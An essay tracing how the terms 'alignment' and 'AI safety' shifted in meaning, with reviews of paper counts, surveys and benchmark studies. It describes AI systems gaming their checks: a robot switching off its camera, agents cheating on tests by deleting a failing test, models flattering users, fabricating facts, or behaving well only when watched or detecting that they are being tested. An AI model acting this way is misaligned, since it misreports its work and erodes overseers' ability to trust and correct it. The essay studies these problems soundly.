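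### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Safety advocates first called the problem "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features that would make an artificial mind "benevolent". He was thinking of minds at least as capable as human ones. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", so a harmless AI that did no good would not have qualified.

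MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in a draft of its research agenda on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, as someone involved recalled in the discussion *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?* On 14 November, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) urged researchers to stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". The person who recalled MIRI's switch also remembered Russell suggesting the word to MIRI. Another participant asked Russell, who said he hadn't coined it.

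Russell worried that a machine maximising a quantity that depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose delivery software chooses a van's speed, its route and how much room it leaves for cyclists, but its only objective is to minimise travel time. Leaving cyclists an extra metre adds a few seconds, so the fastest plan leaves them no room. This can happen as easily with a van as with a superintelligence, and Russell wrote that researchers would have to solve value alignment even for relatively unintelligent systems that work among people. Five months later, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interviewer asked him about "provably aligned" AI as the proper goal of his field.

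MIRI's agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", a narrower usage that excluded the van. But MIRI also broadened the term by dropping "value" from Russell's phrase, because it didn't want people to think that teaching machines human values was the whole problem. Russell and MIRI therefore took up the same word at about the same time and meant different things by it.

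The word then spread quickly. According to a timeline in *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum took its name that July. In April 2020, Wikipedia's editors renamed a passage on "motivation control" to "alignment".

### Accidents and intentions

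*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave machine learning researchers a version of the problem they could experiment on. It described the problem as one of "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example was a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that's the quickest way across the room. If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera, which is an example of what the paper called reward hacking. The other three problems were supervising the robot when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, letting it experiment without doing something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in a socket, and keeping it safe in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

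All of this resembles Russell's van, but Amodei and colleagues deliberately left superintelligence out. They thought extreme scenarios weren't needed and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". David Krueger, a safety researcher who was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses the choice of words in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He writes that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make worries about extinction more respectable, by grouping them with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

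Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, later gave "alignment" its best-known definition. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition is about motives, so more knowledge or skill would make an AI a better assistant but not a more aligned one. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned.

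Christiano's definition is much narrower than MIRI's standard of good outcomes. An AI that tries hard to help and accidentally releases a virus is aligned in his sense, and he says an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake. Keeping a hostile AI in a very secure box might also produce good outcomes, but Christiano doesn't count this as alignment because the box doesn't change what the AI is trying to do.

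### Training on ratings

Chatbot developers needed something they could measure. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

**probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

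The formula has no term for what the developers intended, or for whether an answer is true. If raters prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know", training rewards the mistake. Christiano gave a real case soon after ChatGPT came out, in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. The chatbot often made up facts and defended them when challenged, and he called it misaligned because its designers didn't want that.

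Developers also had to decide what to ask the raters. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares the instructions that different teams gave. Some teams wrote detailed rules, including one that based its definition of safety on Google's AI principles. Others left nearly everything to the raters. Researchers training a "helpful and harmless" assistant wrote in 2022 that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and another team asked only how far raters agreed that a text was aligned with a human value such as morality. All of these projects count as alignment research, but a model could score well under one team's instructions and badly under another's.

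### Advocates look for another word

Some safety advocates thought they were losing control of the word "alignment". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?*, a researcher who preferred "alignment" to "safety" complained that the term was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and might soon need replacing. Christiano worried less about the definition than about what people would associate with the word. He wrote that if firms presented extremely cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found the chatbots annoying might turn against the whole idea. A commenter on his post thought this had already happened, and that alignment now meant "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness both mattered more than politics in the work on ChatGPT.

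Others tried a joking name that no one could mistake for content moderation. A post on MIRI's website (2023) describes its subject as "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". A company can call its chatbot better aligned because it swears less, but it can't plausibly call that progress on notkilleveryoneism. Using a new name is close to Chalmers's suggestion of giving each meaning its own label, except that the advocates gave up the old word instead of numbering it.

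Christiano found the new name amusing but had little patience with the complaint behind it. In the discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he wrote that "there was no time" when alignment meant only keeping AI from killing everyone. Russell's and MIRI's versions were both broader. Christiano called Yudkowsky's definition, which covers whatever research is needed for good outcomes, "absolutely terrible", because anyone who thinks a different problem matters most can then call that problem alignment. He thought the community had defined the term badly, not that anyone had stolen a clear one.

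The person Christiano was answering conceded that alignment had never referred exclusively to existential risk, but maintained that on LessWrong it usually had. They also thought that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better was ordinary capability work. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, but getting it to comply with an instruction it already understands is alignment. The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply when a chatbot gives a bad answer, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the instruction or understood it and didn't comply.

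Krueger gives a different history in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He writes that people invented "alignment" to name the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is how to build a system that people can trust with real power. He has also seen the two terms swap meanings. His 2021 doctoral thesis described "alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "safety", but more recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". *"AI alignment" and uncalibrated discourse on AI*, an Interconnects post by a reinforcement learning researcher, uses the words in the newer way, with alignment as the problem of capturing human values and safety as the effort to reduce existential risk.

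Christiano feared a backlash against the word "alignment", but Krueger says the backlash was against "AI safety". By his account, the Trump administration and technology interests tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early work on racial and gender bias in language models made that easier, and some organisations now say "AI security" instead.

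### What researchers mean by it

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It means a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around because each fills it with its own. They noticed that hardly anyone objects to "alignment" in principle, and collected the things that papers wanted to align AI with:

- people's standards, wants or motives
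- their revealed, stated or idealised preferences
- their intentions, expectations or goals
- norms of communication
- human values, or "social" alignment
- the avoidance of harm and suffering
- the reduction of far-future existential risk

An assistant can't satisfy all of a person's preferences when they conflict with each other. A man who keeps scrolling through videos at 2 a.m. reveals a preference for more videos, states a preference for sleep, and might on reflection want a different phone.

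The list shows that usage varies, but not that the variation causes disputes. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people agree more about extremes than about marginal cases. Raters with very different politics will probably all assume, without being told, that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone commit murder. If that's right, the many meanings of "alignment" matter more in arguments about a chatbot's tone than in arguments about whether AI should kill people.

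A literature review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), also found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, where they existed at all. The review probably understates the problem, because at the full-text stage it kept papers that attempted a definition.

The most detailed count, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), covers the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. It started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and narrowed them by keyword and topic to 790, which three annotators read. The annotators judged that 497 were about alignment, and 281 of those dealt with text and with how AI should behave in society. They labeled each of the 281 by what its authors wanted the system to do, and the most frequent label was "underspecified".

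That label is a little harsh, because the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, and a paper can explain later what its abstract leaves vague. But closer reading of selected papers showed the same problem, especially in work on safety and on values. Dönmez and Falenska also used software to group the abstracts by vocabulary, then sorted the resulting clusters into seven ways of framing alignment.

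| What alignment amounts to | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from people's preferences | 75 |
| Matching values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Refusing harmful requests, even under attack | 32 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Carrying over to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

Progress in one row can be a setback in another. For example, a chatbot that adapts closely to each user will be more willing to help a user who wants something harmful. The fourth row sounds most like the safety advocates' problem, but these researchers want a model to keep refusing when users behave strategically, while the advocates worry that the model itself might behave strategically.

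No row is about keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. This doesn't show that ML researchers ignore the subject, because the study left out 216 alignment papers that weren't about text or lacked the social focus, and researchers who study loss of control often publish at other conferences or on forums. But a student who learned the word "alignment" from these 281 papers could easily think it meant a set of ordinary engineering problems on which the field makes steady progress.

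### Three senses and a worked example

Three meanings matter most in the dispute over whether alignment is going well. In the preference sense, a model is aligned if it does what users and raters prefer. In the intent sense, which is close to Christiano's, it is aligned if it tries to do what its developers intend. In the successor sense, alignment is solved only if far more capable systems, built by the same methods, would still try to do what their developers intend.

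A model can be aligned in one of these senses and not another. A chatbot that flatters people may please its raters even though its developers don't want it to flatter them. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb does what its developers intend but disappoints the user. A model that behaves perfectly today may do so because of supervision that would fail on a more capable model.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a testing company gives three AI agents the same tasks and counts how often each cheats, as the cleaning robot did when it switched off its camera. Agent A, one of the most capable available, cheats in 1% of runs. Agent B cheats in 8%, and Agent C, from the same developer as B, cheats in 60%.

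| Sense | Support for "alignment is going well" | Support for "alignment is unsolved" |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A user who saw everything Agent A did would rarely find it cheating | A user who sees only the finished work may be happy with Agent C, which cheats in most runs |
| Intent | Agent A seldom does something its developers presumably don't want | Every agent cheats sometimes, and Agent C does so in more than half of runs |
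| Successor | One developer has got the rate down to 1% in one of the most capable agents available | The tests don't cover systems whose work people can't check |

In the preference sense of "alignment", the numbers mean little until someone specifies which preferences count. Suppose an agent that can't fix a program deletes the test that the program fails. The user sees every remaining test pass and gives the agent five stars. The agent did well by that rating, but badly by what the user would have preferred with full information.

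The numbers fit the intent sense of "alignment" best. Whether AI is aligned in that sense depends heavily on the agent, since even the two from the same developer are 52 percentage points apart. So "AI is aligned" and "AI is misaligned" are both poor summaries, even if everyone agrees on the definition. The ranking may also partly reflect ability, because a model that can finish a task honestly gains less by cheating, and Agent A might cheat more on harder tasks.

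People could also accept the 1% rate but disagree about whether it's low. If the rate held in ordinary use and each run were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That's tolerable for drafting emails but alarming for running a power station. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, especially if the testers picked tasks that made cheating easy.

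Good results are least useful as evidence of alignment in the successor sense. Suppose one model wouldn't cheat even if nobody could catch it, and another holds back only when somebody might be checking. If each would cheat in about 1% of test runs, Agent A's score is equally likely from both, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which one they have. Bad results are more informative, because developers who can't stop a model from cheating where testers can catch it have little reason to expect better from a successor that testers can't catch.

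If we apply the method of elimination and drop the word "alignment", the optimist's first claim is that Agent A rarely cheats in tests, which a pessimist can accept. The pessimist's first claim is that nobody has shown how to make a superhuman agent trustworthy when people can't check its work, which most optimists can accept. They still disagree about whether success with current models, in the preference and intent senses, makes success with much more capable ones likely. This question concerns how AI systems learn, and experiments can address it.

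### Whether good behaviour carries over

Amodei and colleagues had already described a small version of this problem. Strategies their robot learned for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and they warned that systems in unfamiliar surroundings can make bad decisions silently and unpredictably. A more capable successor makes the problem harder because it can do things the earlier system could not. According to one paper that McKinlay and colleagues quote, greater ability and a wider range of actions are likely to make alignment harder to ensure and failures more damaging.

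A reader of *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone. Christiano said he would first test whether the model could take over if it tried, and he thought GPT-4 couldn't. With a model that could, he would measure whether it ever shifts abruptly to new kinds of reward hacking. If it reliably doesn't, people can be more confident that it won't try to take over. If it does, they can study when this happens and what prevents it.

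A cheating rate alone can't provide this evidence. A developer that wants a better score can train its agent on similar tasks, and the rate may fall without much change in the agent's behavior elsewhere. A more useful test would be to train an agent not to cheat on one kind of task and then watch it on quite different ones.

If each new model's honest behaviour kept carrying over to new tasks, an optimist would have some reason to expect the same of the next model. A pessimist can reply that people could still catch all of those models if they misbehaved, and that a system able to take over might behave well only until it had the chance. Christiano's answer partly supports the pessimist. Once a model might be able to take over, and its training could plausibly lead it to try, he would expect its developers to explain which experiments make them confident that it won't.

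### Dilution or progress

One account is that machine learning researchers diluted the word "alignment". Safety advocates used it for a hard problem about extremely capable machines, ML researchers then applied it to easier problems, and work on those is now mistaken for work on the original. Krueger's two essays give roughly this account, and it is consistent with Dönmez and Falenska's seven framings, none of which includes the hard problem.

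The other explanation is that the problem became testable. Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment*, a November 2022 blog post written while he was working at OpenAI, divided the field into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. He wrote that the Orthodox branch had limited interest in research on existing systems, because the dangers of those systems seemed trivial compared with those of a deceptive superintelligence. The Reform branch thought such research was one of the only ways to find out which ideas worked. Christiano also wanted to practise on current models. Stephen Casper went further and objected to the idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term work.

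The dilution account is only half right as history. Russell included fairly unintelligent machines in 2014, and none of the early definitions was limited to extinction. But the typical example did change. In 2015 someone who heard "alignment" on LessWrong would probably have pictured a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and ten years later someone at a language-processing conference would have pictured a chatbot and a set of ratings. The early definitions were loose enough to cover both examples.

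Even people who follow the debate still disagree about what "alignment" means. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* separates "aimability", the ability to point an AI at any chosen goal, from "goalcraft", the choice of a good one. Respondents to informal Twitter polls split fairly evenly between two definitions. These polls aren't representative, but they suggest that the confusion isn't limited to newcomers.

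Whether the change was progress depends on the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Aaronson, agreed that it was hard to get feedback from reality and said this was one reason for the Orthodox branch's pessimism. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, would show which methods could align an AI that might be deceiving its makers. A similar question is worth asking about any alignment paper. Work on fitting a chatbot to each user's tastes doesn't obviously help with that problem. Christiano's proposal to watch for abrupt shifts to new kinds of reward hacking helps at least partly, because it tests whether a model's good behaviour lasts.

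Some projects could move from one category to the other without changing their methods. Christiano was particularly interested in training models to be honest, and expected this to become harder and more important once people could no longer verify what the models told them. Today a researcher can test a model trained this way by asking it about a known chemical reaction and looking up the answer. If the same training also produced honest reports about reactions no chemist understood, that would be evidence about the problem MIRI had in mind in 2014.

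## What counts as working on AI safety

A safety advocate may say that almost nobody works on AI safety, and an ML researcher may reply that the field already does. Both can be right if the advocate means research on keeping control of machines more capable than people and the researcher means research on making AI less harmful. "Alignment" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to a chatbot's ratings or to systems nobody has built yet. Counting the papers that fit each definition can give a rough idea of how much the definition matters.

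### Counting the papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords in 102,329 papers published at twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used a language model to screen the matches by title and abstract and remove papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

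| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Safety, and papers that mix safety with ethics | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Safety, mixed papers and ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Including ethics more than doubles the total, but even the broadest count comes to only about one paper in sixteen. Still, 9,634 authors had written only papers from the safety group, which is too many people to describe as "almost nobody", even if they are a small share of a large field.

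The share also depends on which conferences are counted. Three of the twelve specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. They published less than 2% of all papers but 23% of those on safety or ethics. Without them, the 6.3% falls to 4.9%.

None of these figures measures what the advocate had in mind. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but also "interpretability", "human feedback" and "out-of-distribution", so a paper on spotting photographs unlike those a classifier was trained on could count as pure safety. The language model's instructions included an example of a safety paper to keep, which presented a new way to make chatbots less likely to generate harmful content. So probably well below 2.8% of these papers are about losing control of AI. The count also leaves out preprints and forums, where many safety advocates publish.

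Keywords are a crude way to sort papers. When Roytburg and Miller tested theirs on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. But the safety keywords also matched 41% of the papers they should not have matched, and the ethics keywords matched 56%. The keywords may perform worse on other papers, because the safety and ethics papers in this test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

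The language model fixed much of this by rejecting 46% of the matches, and two human annotators mostly agreed with its decisions on a sample. But keywords still determined which of the remaining papers were "mixed". "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so the phrase "AI transparency" alone could put a paper in both groups.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also studied who writes papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, safety or ethics, and described these collaborators as "exclusively focused" on one or the other.

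That description is too strong. The analysis covers authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had written both safety and ethics papers. An author who has written only safety papers can't have collaborated with one who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would be on both records. The 17% of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve authors who have written both kinds of paper but whom the calculation assigned to one camp. People who lean towards safety do mostly write with others who lean the same way, but the result doesn't show that they ignore ethics.

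Safety researchers are more closely connected by co-authorship than ethics researchers are. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. The figure for pairs with one researcher from each camp is 16.9%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### What safety papers are about

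In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety research covers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive. The most common concern was noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong or an image is corrupted. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody understands.

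"Undesirable behavior" was the rarest of the eight categories. It includes work on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Loss of control also comes up in the fourth most common category, "lack of control enforcement", which includes misaligned goals as well as work on training language models to follow instructions.

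The search terms favoured robustness. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians were using "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers decades before anyone talked about AI alignment. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it missed most of the research on agents built from language models, and the ranking could look quite different today.

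Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that this breadth challenges the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They worry that framing safety this way excludes researchers who approach it differently, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. Their review is good evidence that the safety literature is broad. But they selected papers for being about safety, so the review can't show how much of machine learning research is about safety. An advocate could also cite it to support the original complaint, since a field whose safety papers are most often about noisy data may well be neglecting loss of control.

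### The definition people give and the one they use

The same person can hold both definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a gap between the concept of safety the field professes (its manifest concept) and the one it applies (its operative concept). Many researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI, but in practice they often treat it as the study of catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety gave a broad definition and then described the field as "particularly concerned" with existential risks.

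An argument could easily start when an advocate accepts the broad definition but counts only the people who fit the narrow one, and so says that almost nobody works on safety. To someone who has spent ten years studying biased hiring software, that sounds either ignorant or insulting.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to use the broad definition. They argue that a good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and should help reduce harm. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that their training data contains both. A narrow definition also rewards presentation, because if two teams ran similar experiments, only the one that linked its results to future systems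 would get credit for safety research.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect a broad AI safety community to prevent more harm than a narrow one, because it would judge every project by how much harm the project was likely to prevent. Catastrophic risks might then get less attention, but the two argue that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on them would still come first if it prevented more harm, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it wouldn't.

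That reply works only if somebody compares the projects, and a broad total makes it easy to skip that comparison. A health ministry could truthfully announce record spending on medical research in a year when it spent nothing on malaria. Similarly, the 6.3% could rise to 10% without any new papers on losing control of AI. But people can fix this under either definition by publishing a separate count for each problem.

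The label has practical consequences, so part of this dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect whose research gets taken seriously and which experts politicians consult. They think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that organisations funding safety should be open to projects that never mention catastrophe. Someone could agree with them about what every researcher is doing and still oppose these changes for fear that they would draw money away from work on catastrophic risk.

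### What ML authors want

Most ML authors don't think the field does enough AI safety research, which is another possible meaning of "we already do". In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of 1,329 ML authors said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a figure of about 48% for 2016.

The 2023 question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks, "beyond what is already accomplished" by making systems more capable. Its examples included interpretability, formal verification, policy and long-term existential risks. One version also listed work on bias, but this made no significant difference (p = 0.56). With this many respondents, a large effect would almost certainly have shown up.

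That suggests the 70% doesn't depend on whether the list includes bias. Both versions were broad, though, so the result doesn't show how people would have answered about loss of control alone. A respondent who wanted more work on policy and one who wanted more work on extinction risk could both choose "more", so some of the apparent agreement may be false.

The surveys also included a narrower question, based on Stuart Russell's 2014 warning about machines with incomplete objectives. Respondents read a summary or excerpt of his argument, so they could answer the question without agreeing on what "AI safety" meant.

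| Respondents who thought that... | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important (2016) or very important (2023) | 34% | 41% |
| It is among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |

In 2023, 54% put the problem in one of the top two categories of importance, up from 39% in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because the published labels differ slightly and the later survey covered six publication venues instead of two. Respondents in 2023 saw the problem as more important and much harder than those in 2016 did, but they still didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In 2016, 63% had called it less valuable and 8% more valuable.

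About 70% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem. Writing on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander combined that figure with respondents' views on how soon advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly it might improve, and estimated that about 14% believed AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile". He was puzzled that only 1.4% thought the problem was much more valuable to work on than others, and wondered whether respondents were like people who agree that they should give their luxury money to the poor but don't.

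The 14% is shaky, as Alexander acknowledged, because it comes from multiplying three percentages as if the beliefs were unrelated. The charge of inconsistency isn't very convincing either. Alexander suggested that researchers found the danger plausible but didn't see much point in working on it yet, just as an engineer can think earthquakes are a serious danger to bridges without wanting to do calculations before anyone has chosen a site. If he is right, researchers disagree with safety advocates about what research can usefully achieve now, and redefining safety research won't resolve that.

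### Does the work make AI safer?

A paper can count as safety research even if it does nothing for safety beyond making models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark:

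**capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety score**

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score is always better.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages; researchers use it to study the supervision of capable AI | 88.8% |
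| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It withstands prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
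| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that the model was safer without having done any safety research.

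Whether research counts as safety work can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the same questions, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

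Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety within machine learning as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability. This is narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition in that it excludes making chatbots give answers people prefer, as measured by the usual benchmarks, and broader than the advocates' in that it can include work on stereotypes that has nothing to do with extinction.

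It's too strict to exclude work from AI safety because it improves a property that correlates with general capabilities. A hospital would want an AI system to avoid medical misconceptions whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger model. A correlation across different models also doesn't show what a technique does to any one of them. A technique could make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even if capable models are usually more truthful.

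The high correlations also support the view that ordinary progress will take care of safety. If models make fewer false claims as they become more capable, that problem may need less special effort. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. In their data, more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for weapons.

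### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, later excluding eight of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other benchmarks for the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative.

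In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

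Tests of refusal were an exception because their results didn't simply reflect capability. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. A concept such as bias may have several parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that tests with the same label are badly made when their results disagree. But a single score for "safety" would hide those differences.

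Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar problems in tests of AI agents. Three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, in which models judge records of other agents' behaviour, it was the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a model can score as safe because it is incapable. On R-Judge's main measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

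Wang and colleagues also compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour on other benchmarks. Models that knew more were better at customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The study was small and exploratory, with one run per benchmark of each model, all released in 2024 and 2025. The second result is therefore suggestive at best, though it points in the same direction as the results for sycophancy.

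*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a broad label can make research coverage look wider than it is. It defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and reviews 210 benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks that their designers had specified in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 looked for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipated. Only two were designed in a way that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour.

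### Will ordinary engineering be enough?

Without the term "AI safety", the advocate's claim is that few researchers study how people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. An ML researcher can accept that and reply that few need to, because work on robustness, monitoring and misuse will also prevent the catastrophes that could follow. The advocate doubts that it will. Agreeing on a definition of "AI safety" would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what will happen.

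Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of hate speech and bomb instructions supports the researcher, since filtering the training data could reduce both. But they admit that applying lessons from today's models to future ones means assuming the two will be similar enough, which is more plausible in some cases than in others. A method for supervising a system that only writes text may not work on one that acts in the world.

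The benchmark results suggest that capability alone will improve some properties and worsen others, which doesn't settle the question for either side. But ordinary engineering also includes fixing faults, so developers who find that a model flatters its users can train it not to. Safety advocates worry about the faults that developers can't find, or find too late.

Even people who favour a broad definition of AI safety disagree about how closely it resembles traditional safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see the field as a natural extension of traditional safety engineering, and compare testing AI agents in simulated environments to using flight simulators in aviation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. A flight simulator is useful because an aircraft can't detect that it's in one, but a capable agent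 might be able to. Safety advocates expect at least some problems of this kind to need research that almost nobody would otherwise do.
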